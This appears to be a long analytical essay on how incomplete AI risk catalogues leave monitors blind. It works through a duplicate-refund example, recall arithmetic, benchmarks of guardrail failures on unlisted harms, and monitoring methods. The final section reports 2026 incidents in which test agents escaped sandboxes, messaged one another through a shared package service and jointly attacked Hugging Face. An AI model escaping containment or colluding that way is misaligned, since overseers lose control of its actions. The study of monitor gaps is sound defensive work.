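Limits on scope are often sensible. A law on systemic risk has no reason to cover a shop's duplicate refunds, and a framework that tried to cover everything would be unusable. Problems start when people rely on a list outside the setting it was written for. A retailer that buys access to a model may read in the provider's framework that the provider has assessed its risks, and assume this covers the retailer's own deployment. But the provider has assessed only systemic risks and expects its customers to assess the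 rest. As a result, nobody may have checked the payment service, even if the law and the framework are each complete within their own scope.

### Whether taxonomies help

Catalogues usually begin with a taxonomy, which classifies risks under headings. Koessler and Schuett are the source of both the recommendation to use one and the warning about it that Ziosi and colleagues passed on. They reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and gave their highest rating, "strongly recommended", to only three, including risk typologies and taxonomies. They argue that such a classification organises the whole field of risk, supplies material for many other techniques and can reveal additional risks.

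The fault-tree experiments strengthen the warning about a false sense of completeness. The full tree for the car was in effect a small taxonomy, with headings and examples. With three headings removed, it still looked complete, and people barely adjusted their estimates. The credibility effect, if it is real, should be stronger for a published taxonomy, which has a tidier layout and better-known authors than a psychologist's diagram.

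But the experiments tested people judging a finished list, whereas Koessler and Schuett's case concerns people still writing one. Writers who see a heading they had not thought of are prompted to consider it. Students who saw the ignition branch attributed a substantial share of the delays to ignition, and those who did not see it mostly behaved as if ignition never failed. This is as much evidence for using a broad taxonomy as it is against trusting a narrow one. The same document can reduce its writers' blind spots and make its readers overconfident in it.

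Koessler and Schuett distinguish typologies, which are derived from concepts, from taxonomies, which are derived from data. The warning applies to classifications without empirical data, which suggests adding data to them. For AI, that data would mostly be incidents, subject to all the selection described above, so a classification built on them may be well supported for publicised harms but omit the rest. Combining the sources is safer than choosing one, because their biases differ. Model cards cover technical faults well, researchers' frameworks cover slow social harms, and incident records cover fraud. None of them covers failures specific to one organisation's connections and procedures well.

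On balance, the case for taxonomies is stronger, provided that people use the headings to generate scenarios. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques, and Dubé-Rioux and Russo's result suggests why the extra work matters. If the retailer's staff take "system failures" from a published list and write down five ways a refund could go wrong under it, they have a fair chance of thinking of the lost confirmation. Copying only the heading into their catalogue would make the list look fuller and give the next reader less reason to ask what is missing.

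## How a missing scenario becomes a missing alert

The retailer's engineers, analysts and testers can all work carefully from the four-entry catalogue and still let the repeated refund through, because the risks an organisation identifies determine what it measures, mitigates and monitors (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, 2025).

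### Five stages of one omission

Suppose a customer returns an $80 kettle, and the agent refunds it twice after a time-out. The fraud monitor needs the account, amount and date of each refund to count claims, so the log holds those fields but not the order number. Anyone who reads the log later will find two $80 refunds to one account, which is also what two returned kettles would look like. This gap is hard to repair afterwards, because a new rule can search only the fields that the old records contain.

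There is also no detector that compares refunds with purchases, so the order number would have gone unused even if an engineer had logged it for another reason.

The alert limits don't help either. The fraud team has set an alert for any single refund over $500 because it expects dishonest customers to claim for expensive goods. Two $80 refunds wouldn't trigger it. Neither would 500 duplicate refunds of $80 each during one long outage, although together they would cost the retailer $40,000. A limit on the day's total might have caught them, but the fraud entry gave nobody a reason to set one.

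Suppose an alert goes off anyway, because the customer often returns goods and the extra refund takes her over the monthly limit. The alert goes to the fraud team, whose form has boxes for confirmed fraud, suspected fraud and false alarm. The analyst sees that the customer is honest and ticks "false alarm". The engineer who could correct the retry rule never hears about the duplicate refund, because duplicate payments have no triage category and no owner. After enough of these cases, the team may even raise the limit to reduce false alarms.

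Real classifiers also raise alarms that are little use for triage. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports how well several guardrails, models that screen the text entering or leaving an AI system, separate safe from unsafe content and name the type of harm. It uses F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. LlamaGuard2-8B scored 65.5 out of 100 for spotting unsafe content but averaged only 2.3 across categories for naming the type of harm. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 90.6 and 69.0. Some of the original gap may reflect different category labels rather than confusion about the content, but whoever receives a mislabelled alert still has to work out who should handle it.

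Testing before launch does not reveal the missing alert, because the retailer's testers work from the same catalogue as the engineers. They write 50 cases for each of the four entries, and none of the cases simulates a lost confirmation. The monitors detect 190 of the 200 cases, and the retailer reports recall of 95%.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dependence in the framework it recommends. Analysts' models of how a system could cause harm guide the design of tests, the tests guide data collection, and the data then help to correct the models. This process works well for estimating the likelihood of scenarios already in the models, but it is much weaker at revealing missing ones because the tests are unlikely to produce data about them. The paper warns of "unknown knowns", risks that blind spots in the method hide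 and that often surface in deployment.

Fixing one stage achieves little without fixing the others. Logging the order number produces no alert if there is no rule to check it, and adding a rule without an owner gives the fraud team one more kind of false alarm.

### Listed scenarios that nobody monitors

A scenario can be in the catalogue and still have no working monitor. Suppose the retailer postpones the second language model that was meant to check replies against the written policy, because it costs too much to run. The agent starts telling customers that they have 60 days to return goods, when the policy allows 30. No alert goes off, and the customer-service manager finds out weeks later from a complaint. The repeated refund would probably be discovered in much the same way.

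The two gaps need different repairs. The catalogue already has an entry for false statements of policy, with its sign, telemetry and recipient, so someone with a budget has to switch the monitor on. An auditor can find such gaps by asking to see the monitor for each entry. The same audit would miss the repeated refund, because the catalogue has no entry for it. To repair a missing scenario, staff have to write the entry and take it through all five stages. They should also ask why they missed it in their search, since the same cause may have hidden other scenarios. For example, a lost confirmation could just as easily make the agent issue a gift card twice.

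Staff can check whether a scenario was missing from the catalogue or listed but unmonitored by reading the version from before the harm, because people tend to edit the list once they know what happened. If staff mistake a missing scenario for an unmonitored one, they will write a single new rule and leave their method of searching for hazards unchanged. If they make the opposite mistake, they will spend money on a workshop about new hazards when they should have spent it on a monitor for one already listed.

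### True recall

A simple formula shows how much an incomplete catalogue reduces recall. Let *c* be the share of harmful events that the catalogue covers, *d* the monitors' recall on those events, and *e* the rate of incidental detection among the rest. True recall is then

*R* = *cd* + (1 − *c*)*e*

Suppose *c* = 0.9, *d* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.1. These values are illustrative, as are the inputs to the next calculation. Out of 1,000 harmful events, the catalogue covers 900, and the monitors detect 855 of them. They also detect 10 of the other 100 by luck. True recall is 86.5%, while recall measured in the tests is 95%. The monitors miss 135 events, and 90 of these, or two thirds, come from missing scenarios.

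An organisation that sees only its test results will probably try to improve its detectors. Raising *d*, the detection rate for covered events, from 0.95 to 0.99 removes four fifths of the misses on those events, but total misses fall only from 13.5% to 9.9%. Even perfect detectors would miss the 9% of events that the catalogue doesn't cover. If staff instead found enough missing scenarios to raise *c*, the share of events covered, from 0.91 to 0.95, and monitored them as well as the others, total misses would fall to about 9.8% without any improvement in *d*.

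The test report stays the same whatever the value of *c*:

| Share of events covered (*c*) | Recall reported by tests | True recall | Share of misses from missing scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 94.2% | 15% |
| 90% | 95% | 86.5% | 67% |
| 70% | 95% | 69.5% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% | 52.5% | 95% |

Better detectors are the right investment when a catalogue is nearly complete. When it is less complete, better detectors would not prevent most of the misses. An organisation cannot tell from its test results how complete its catalogue is.

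The share *c* counts events, not scenarios, so a catalogue that omits one common scenario can have a lower *c* than one that omits ten rare ones. The formula gives every event equal weight, however much damage it does. Listed scenarios without a monitor count as covered and should reduce *d*, but if testers write cases only for the monitors that exist, the reported *d* is too high as well.

Incidental detection also helps only if the alert isn't dismissed at triage. When the fraud analyst closes the alert about the kettle as a false alarm, the retailer gains nothing from it, so counting alerts will overstate *e*. An organisation can deliberately raise *e* by using monitors that don't require a named scenario.

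### What a quiet month shows

People often take a lack of alerts as a sign that all is well. How much this should reassure them depends on whether the monitors would detect the harm.

Keep the same values of *d* and *e*, and suppose that the monitors raise no false alarms. Before the month begins, the retailer puts the chance of a listed harmful event at 10% and the chance of an unlisted one at 5%. The month passes without an alert. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that each kind of event happened anyway is

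listed: (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

unlisted: (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

The month without alerts is strong evidence against fraud, leaks and the other listed events, but almost no evidence about the repeated refund. At the start of the month, a listed event was twice as likely as an unlisted one. By the end, an unlisted event was about eight times as likely as a listed one. A manager who takes an empty alert screen to mean that nothing is wrong will be most mistaken about the harms nobody thought of.

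A longer period without an alert may add very little evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular fault has been present since the start of the year. If the monitors had an independent 10% chance of detecting it each month, twelve months without an alert would reduce that probability to about 1.5%. But a rule that misses an $80 duplicate in January will miss it in February for the same reason, so the probability would stay near 4.5% all year.

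### Classifiers on unseen harm categories

Few studies measure this effect directly. A full measurement would need a catalogue in use, the monitors built from it, and an independent count of every harmful event over the same period, including events the catalogue doesn't list. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 test a safety classifier on kinds of harm absent from its design or training. They give some idea of *e* for the categories they tested, but no information about *c*.

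*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test. Gehrmann and colleagues, who work at the financial data company Bloomberg, wrote a list of risks for investment firms and their technology suppliers, including disclosure of confidential information, financial misconduct and biased investment advice. Testers then attacked several of the company's question-answering systems in four red-teaming exercises, producing 10,400 requests. Annotators judged 5,898 of them unsafe under the new list. Gehrmann and colleagues ran the requests through four guardrails built on general lists of harms such as violence and hate speech. They tried each guardrail with its normal instructions and again with the financial categories added.

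| Guardrail | F1 its developers claim on their own tests | F1 on the financial requests | Recall, normal instructions | Recall, categories added | False alarms on ordinary business queries, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | not given | 0.13 | 7% | 2% | 0% and 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% and 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.28 | 17% | 22% | 0.5% and 0.8% |
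| ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 0.17 | 10% | 35% | 0% and 32.8% |

With normal instructions, the guardrails missed 78% to 93% of the unsafe requests. Most did not flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a stock-market fund that is harmless in ordinary conversation but can lead a regulated firm's system to give improper advice. The guardrails caught 1% to 14% of requests for confidential information, even though a flag in any category counted as a success.

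Naming the missing categories in the guardrails' instructions helped little. Llama Guard did worse, and ShieldGemma gained recall only by flagging a third of ordinary business queries, which would make it unusable. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had limited each guardrail to its original categories. The missing scenarios were now listed but still had no effective monitor.

The exercise doesn't measure how often such requests occur, since the testers chose what to attack and relied heavily on prompts meant to get around safeguards. Missing categories explain only part of the low recall. Three of the guardrails reached F1 scores of only 0.34 to 0.58 on content that could embarrass a firm on social media, even though this content overlaps most with the guardrails' own categories. A supplier's figure for *d* may therefore not hold in a new setting, even for harms that the supplier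 listed.

Some guardrails can detect specialist harms that others miss. *Poly-Guard* (2025) scores guardrails on requests that break financial rules. Azure Content Safety and the smaller ShieldGemma model scored zero on every category in one set of rules, but LLM Guard averaged about 0.8 on the same set.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a guardrail in daily use at the Chinese security company Sangfor from April to June 2026. They built test sets, mostly from customer traffic, for threats that had got past it. Three of these threats were kinds of harm absent from its training data. The table gives the guardrail's F1 scores out of 100.

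| Harm category | Guardrail at the start | After training on the category |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 |

The guardrail's initial recall on gambling was 42.6%, but its scores of 77 to 94 on six public safety benchmarks did not reveal its gaps. According to Ming and colleagues, such gaps are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. After three updates that trained the guardrail on other threats, its gambling score had reached only 60.0. It rose to 98.6 once the company added gambling itself to the training.

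These scores probably understate how often the guardrail happens to catch unlisted harms. Ming and colleagues chose threats because the guardrail had missed them, so any unlisted harm it caught from the start would have been left out of the study. The company built the guardrail, the updates and the tests, so the scores of nearly 99 need independent confirmation. The initial failures are easier to believe, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own product.

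Guardrails that screen content are even less suited to catching the repeated refund, because every message in it is polite. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected records of AI agents that cause harm with no attacker involved. Its categories include losing track of the state of a task, for example by repeating an action or misreading whether a tool succeeded. The main test used 536 synthetic records, 400 with a harmful failure and 136 without. The published scores imply that LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 42 of the 400 harmful runs, Qwen3Guard-8B flagged five and ShieldGemma-9B flagged one. The illustrative value of 0.1 for *e* is therefore about right for LlamaGuard3-8B and too high for the other two.

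Three guardrails designed for agents score much higher, with F1 scores of 78 to 84 on harmful runs, but none beat the score of about 85 that a guardrail would get by flagging every run, since three quarters of the runs were harmful. Two of the three did flag nearly every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, was more balanced, averaging 80 across harmful and harmless runs, compared with 91 for trained people.

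These scores are for complete records, which a monitor doesn't have while the agent is still working. When Wang and colleagues cut off the harmful runs just after the first risky action, the best model's average fell to 64. The records are also artificial, because a model inserted errors into runs that had gone well, and people then checked the results.

In one experiment, a classifier still detected some risks that were missing from its training data. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, picked four risk topics at random, removed every example of them from the training data and retrained their classifier. It detected three of the topics about as well as before. F1 stayed at 98.9 for disinformation, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. For copyright violations, it fell from 87.3 to 62.2.

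The random choice makes this a fairer test of an average category than Sangfor's list of known failures. The test also suggests that incidental detection depends on having similar categories in the training data. That data still included other kinds of misinformation and toxic language, which are similar to disinformation and violence, but probably less that was similar to copyright. Leaving out a scenario that resembles a listed one may therefore reduce recall only slightly, but the repeated refund resembles none of the retailer's four entries.

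### Tests that share the catalogue's blind spots

Islam and Surdeanu's result may also partly reflect the source of their test data. The four removed topics came from the same dataset as the training data, so the classifier had already seen text of the same style and format. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows how much this can matter. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read the prompts. He measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt.

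When training and test examples came from the same datasets, the classifier for one widely used model scored 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the score fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. Fomin attributes much of it to shortcuts. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, such as office emails, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

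Fomin changed the source of the examples rather than removing a kind of harm, so his gap doesn't measure the effect of a missing scenario. It does show that the reported *d* can be too high even for listed harms if testers draw their cases from the material used to build the monitors. The retailer's testers would run this risk if they reused the sample conversations the engineers used to set the rules.

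One remedy is to design the test categories independently of the training categories. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guardrail whose developers did this, arranging the test categories in a tree with 52 at the lowest level. The two lists group the same hazards differently. For example, only the test list puts child safety under health. A guardrail that had merely memorised its training labels would do badly on such a test.

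But the two lists cover similar areas of harm, so both could easily omit a harm the developers never considered. A second list is most useful when its writers start from different material. If the retailer gave the job to someone who had never seen the catalogue and worked from the payment service's error messages, that person could hardly avoid writing a test case for a lost confirmation.

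## Whether monitors can detect scenarios nobody listed

Monitors built from a catalogue catch a missing scenario only by luck, so it is tempting to conclude that monitoring can never find what the catalogue omits. The argument has three steps:

1. A monitor detects only what its designers built it to detect.
2. Designers build monitors to detect only what the catalogue contains.
3. Therefore, no monitor detects a missing scenario.

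There is good evidence for both premises. Developers who train a guardrail on synthetic examples generate those examples from a list of harms. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes such a guardrail, the list's level of detail limits what the guardrail can cover. Broad headings are not enough. *NodeSyn* (2026) tested three leading guard models on finely differentiated unsafe queries, and the models judged as safe 50% to 81% of the queries on medical advice and 47% to 73% of those on self-harm.

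Training on known harms can make a monitor worse at detecting others. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, trained a small language model on 153,581 examples of good and bad behaviour by AI systems. They tested it on unseen cases of specification gaming, in which a system exploits a loophole in how a task is set or scored instead of doing the task. The model missed 49% of these cases before training and 70% afterwards.

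But the argument needs both premises to hold without exception, and they don't. Incidental detection is an exception to the first. Islam and Surdeanu say their classifier succeeded on unseen topics because it learned signals that many kinds of unsafe request share. *HaloGuard 1.0* also notes that the limit it describes doesn't apply in the same way to guardrails trained on collected data, which can contain harms that nobody listed.

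Designers can also build monitors without consulting a catalogue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, so people need to supervise the agent while it runs. Four kinds of monitor can help them do this without a named scenario.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector compares a system's activity with a baseline, a record of its normal behavior, and raises an alert when the two differ by more than a set amount. The retailer could record a month of refund sessions, noting how many refund orders the agent sent in each and the time between them. Most sessions would contain one order, so a session with two orders thirty seconds apart would stand out, even if nobody had thought of a lost confirmation.

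*ProvAgent* (2026) applies this idea to computer intrusions. It represents each program's behaviour as a point *z* in a space where similar behaviours lie close together. From harmless records it works out a centre *μ* and a radius *R* for each type of program, and it raises an alert if

‖*z* − *μ*‖ > *R*

or if the point fits another type of program better. A web server that starts behaving like a file-search tool therefore triggers an alert, although nobody has described the attack behind it.

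A detector needs records that show the unusual behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only an agent's tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, which an organisation can collect at the gateway they pass through. This would suit a retailer that rents its model and cannot see the model's reasoning. But tool calls alone may not show whether two refunds are for two returned kettles or the same kettle refunded twice. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes detectors that rely on explicit signals, such as a count of refund orders, from monitors that interpret an agent's actions in light of its task.

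The baseline also has to be free of the failures the detector should catch. Suppose confirmations were already getting lost during the month of recording, and one session in 500 contained a duplicate refund. A detector set to flag the most unusual 0.1% of such sessions could catch at most half of the duplicates, and it might catch none. Alerts based on average performance are even less useful, and *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that they create false confidence. Five duplicates among 2,000 refunds of similar size would raise the day's total by only 0.25%, too little for anyone to notice.

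Published scores are high but hard to apply to live use. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic tests, at 32 milliseconds per check. Language models used as judges scored up to 0.95 but took more than half a second per check. If half the runs in a test are anomalous, an F1 score of 0.90 can mean 90% recall with false alarms on 10% of normal runs, which would be far too many for a busy service.

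The tests also use anomalies that somebody designed, so they leave out any kind the designers did not think of. *TrajAD* (2026) creates its anomalies by altering correct runs and letting the agent continue, and finds that general-purpose models have difficulty recognising them.

### Rules on what must always hold

An invariant is a condition that should stay true whatever else happens. For the retailer, one such condition applies to every order:

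total refunded ≤ total paid

When the agent refunds the $80 kettle twice, the total refunded is $160 and the rule raises an alert. The rule has no condition about time-outs, so it would also catch a clerk and the agent refunding the same order, or a fraudster who found a new way to be paid twice. The rule's author has to know which result is unacceptable but doesn't have to foresee how it could happen.

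Software can enforce such a rule before the agent acts. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply to financial transactions (the event) above a threshold (the condition) and ask the user to confirm them (the response). The retailer's version would compare each refund order with the payment and hold any order that exceeds it for a clerk.

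Other rules concern the order of actions, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that its system for enforcing such rules achieved 100% conformance and no harm on several benchmarks. The result is impressive, but it covers only the rules someone had written and doesn't show how much harm would fall outside them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks could also increase the number of tasks an agent completed, because they stopped unnoticed errors that would have made the task unrecoverable.

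*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, notes that runtime rules guarantee safety only for one step or a short sequence, and that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task safely. If the retailer's first payment had failed but the log counted it as paid, the rule would block the retry and the customer would get nothing. A rule that counts only the refunds the agent saw confirmed can just as easily make the opposite error. It would find one payment for the kettle and miss the duplicate, because the other confirmation never arrived. To avoid both errors, the rule has to use the payment service's own records, matched to the order number.

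An invariant raises few false alarms if its condition always holds. The retailer may sometimes refund more than the purchase price to cover return postage, so the rule would need an exception. It would also need to count gift cards, or the agent could issue one twice without breaking the rule. Many harms have no such condition; for example, nobody can write an inequality that separates sound investment advice from biased advice.

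### Language models asked a broad question

For harms of that kind, an organisation can give the agent's records to a second language model and ask a broad question, such as whether the agent harmed anyone or exceeded its permissions.

Anthropic used a monitor of this kind when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. A model summarised each interaction in a few hundred tokens. It then summarised the summaries, usually for one user at a time, and sorted the results by seriousness so that staff knew which to review. Anthropic gave the model a list of potential harms and also instructed it to flag overtly harmful use that the list didn't precisely describe. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although the list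 did not explicitly cover such purchases.

This is a direct counterexample to the strong claim, but it is only one example, and it comes from the company that built the monitor. Staff judged that 96% of the interaction summaries were accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues give no recall or false-alarm rate for harms outside the list.

How well such a monitor works depends on the question. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work. In some, a user pursued a harmful goal over several requests. In others, the harmful instruction came from material the agent read, such as an email. The table compares two monitors that used the same language model and read the whole conversation. AUC is the chance that the monitor ranks a random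 harmful run above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recall is the share of harmful runs the monitor catches with false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor judges | Source of the harm | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the requests taken together | User | 0.960 | 95.6% |
| Intent of the requests taken together | Material the agent read | 0.521 | None possible; at least 63% false alarms |
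| The agent's current action | User | 0.952 | 94.3% |
| The agent's current action | Material the agent read | 0.985 | 99.7% |

The question about the requests worked well when the user was harmful but was useless when the user was innocent. Asking about the agent's action worked in both cases, which suggests that a monitor is more likely to catch an unlisted harm if its question doesn't assume where harm comes from. However, the researchers designed the test with both threats in mind, and a single language model wrote all the agents' actions. Pramod and colleagues say that any written safety specification is incomplete, and that benchmark results therefore probably overestimate real-world safety.

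Detection must also be timely. In 95% of the runs where the agent had read a harmful instruction, the monitor that judged actions raised its first alert after the first harmful step and before the harm was complete. It did so in only 43% of the runs with a harmful user, mostly because it alerted too early. When the agent refused a harmful request outright, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs on most models.

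Results vary greatly with the choice of model. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of harmful and harmless responses to the same task. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Requiring a monitor to quote evidence reduced misses on explicit safety violations but greatly increased false alarms.

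A language model asked a broad question can still miss the repeated refund. If the question is whether the agent harmed the customer, the model could correctly answer no, because the customer gained $80. The question also has to cover losses to the retailer.

### Grouping records of use

Some harms can't be seen in any single record. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for them by grouping conversations. A language model first writes a note on what each conversation is about. Software converts the notes into lists of numbers, giving similar notes similar numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the notes into groups. A language model then titles each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

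In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a better monitor for individual conversations would not have helped. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. They already had a rule against coordinated abuse, so they could recognise the unexpected pattern Clio had found as a known harm.

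Anthropic also ran Clio after it released Claude's computer-operating feature in October 2024, because its staff thought they could not anticipate every risk. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check existing classifiers. For each group of conversations, they compared how often the classifiers flagged them with how concerning a separate model rated them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

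In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The test did not measure what share of unforeseen harms Clio would reveal. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is unsuitable for rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Later work groups failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) turns records of failed runs into written explanations, groups them without predefined labels, and uses the groups to improve monitoring. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 failures in 347 artificial test environments and derived 536 descriptions from them. In one, an agent passes a customer to a human and then skips the required closing steps. Both methods start from runs already identified as failures. The retailer's log would record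 a repeated refund as a success, so neither method would group it.

*Insights Generator* (2026) avoids part of this problem by telling a language model to explore successful runs too, and to look for steps that an agent should have taken but didn't. The model predicts what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, then searches the records for similar text. It typically forms its hypotheses from 50 to 200 records. If ten sessions in a million were harmful, a random sample of 200 would have a 0.2% chance of including any of them, so sampling suits common failures. A targeted search can find rarer failures if the model searches for the right thing.

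Grouping failures doesn't replace a catalogue either. *LOGOS* (2025), which describes an AI tool for qualitative research, compared the tool's groups with an established list of agent failures. Several groups matched nothing on the list, including errors in handling passwords and misuse of external software. But two failures on the list, conversation resets and withheld information, had no matching group.

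### The base-rate problem

Monitors that look for anything unusual or harmful have to search a great deal of harmless activity. Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million sessions, ten of which are harmful. A detector has 50% recall and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless sessions:

true alerts: 10 × 0.5 = 5

false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only five of the roughly 1,000 alerts are true. If each alert takes five minutes to check, one person would need about two working weeks to check them all. If the team has time to check only 100, chosen at random, it has a 41% chance of seeing at least one true alert.

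In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) showed that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what such a detector can achieve. In the example, perfect recall would raise the proportion of true alerts to only about 1%. For half the alerts to be true at 50% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about five in a million. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, which is reasonable for comparing monitors but would produce about 100,000 false alerts here.

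*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma this creates for security staff, because acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. A second check can filter the alerts from the first. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, four or five true alerts would remain among about ten false ones. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and a second language model may be misled by the same odd but harmless session as the first.

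The problem is much less serious for frequent harms. If an outage caused 500 duplicate refunds, the detector would catch about 250 of them. These would make up one in five alerts, and their similarity would help staff notice the cause. The problem is also less serious for strict rules, because a comparison of refunds with payments rarely flags a correct refund. It is most serious when anomaly detectors and broad questions are used to guard against rare harms.

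### Interpreting an unfamiliar alert

A correct alert helps only if somebody understands it. An analyst who receives the alert "refund session far from baseline" has no catalogue entry to explain what may have gone wrong. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes a similar problem in intrusion detectors, which tend to produce scattered local anomalies instead of evidence organised for an investigator.

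Automatic labels may not help. *ProGuard* (2025) removed a random half of the categories from several lists of harms, then asked models whether each unsafe item belonged to one of the remaining categories or to none. Most models struggled with this, so an alert about an unlisted harm could easily go to the wrong team, as the kettle alert did.

Sumers and colleagues had their monitor cite representative interactions so that staff could check its conclusion against the original records. The retailer could do the same and add a triage category for unexplained alerts, assigned to someone who understands both the agent and the payment service. That person would see two orders, one time-out and one purchase, and could probably work out what had happened.

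### Detection from outside

People outside the organisation sometimes notice what its monitors miss, as Sangfor's customers did with gambling requests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends giving users a way to report unexpected behaviour and matching each report to the agent's records from that session. Without those records, a complaint such as "I was paid twice" is hard to trace to a cause.

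The delay before anyone reports a fault depends on who is harmed and whether they have a reason to speak up. Suppose one in 200 customers who are paid twice reports it. On average, the retailer will make 200 duplicate payments before it hears of one. At 20 duplicates a week and $80 each, that takes ten weeks and costs $16,000. If the fault instead left customers unpaid and half of them complained, the first complaint would come after about two cases. An auditor who reconciles the accounts once a year would find either fault, but perhaps many months after it began.

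Another organisation's incident report can also prompt a search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company began an investigation in July 2026 because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment. Anthropic reported incidents of its own on July 30. Such a warning depends on somebody else having been harmed first, but it can reach an organisation before that organisation has suffered any harm itself.

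### How much of the strong claim survives

Monitors can detect some scenarios that nobody listed. A rule that compares refunds with payments would detect the repeated refund even if nobody had imagined a lost confirmation, and Anthropic's monitors have found harmful uses that their instructions didn't list. The strong claim that monitors can't do this is false in general, though it fairly describes an organisation that builds all its monitors from its catalogue. Such an organisation could build other monitors.

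Every monitor still depends on choices that somebody made in advance, even if none of them names a scenario: which records to keep, which period to treat as normal, which rule to enforce or how to word a question. A scenario nobody listed can escape every monitor. The most likely to escape is a rare harm that looks like ordinary activity and breaks no definite rule, such as a single piece of bad advice in a polite conversation. Even if a monitor flags it, reviewers may overlook the alert among a thousand false ones.

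No one knows how often monitors catch unlisted harms. Clio and hierarchical summarization found some in live use, but nobody counted the harms they missed. The benchmarks count misses, but only for harms their designers thought of.

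## What the 2026 agent incidents show about missing scenarios

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments with no direct internet access, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI staff had noticed an agent using a message board more than six weeks before the attack.

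### From the first message to the breach

OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August 2026. Its agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that many of them shared. On May 12, during a training run, an agent could not reach a file that its task required, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own, and they gradually came to use the service as a message board.

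By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated training run wrote files to Hugging Face through other people's accounts. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this incident with the July attack, but it was the kind of precursor that Lewis's committee wanted reactor analysts to examine as soon as it appeared.

The table shows what OpenAI's staff saw and did. ExploitGym, the evaluation in the table, tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

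| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
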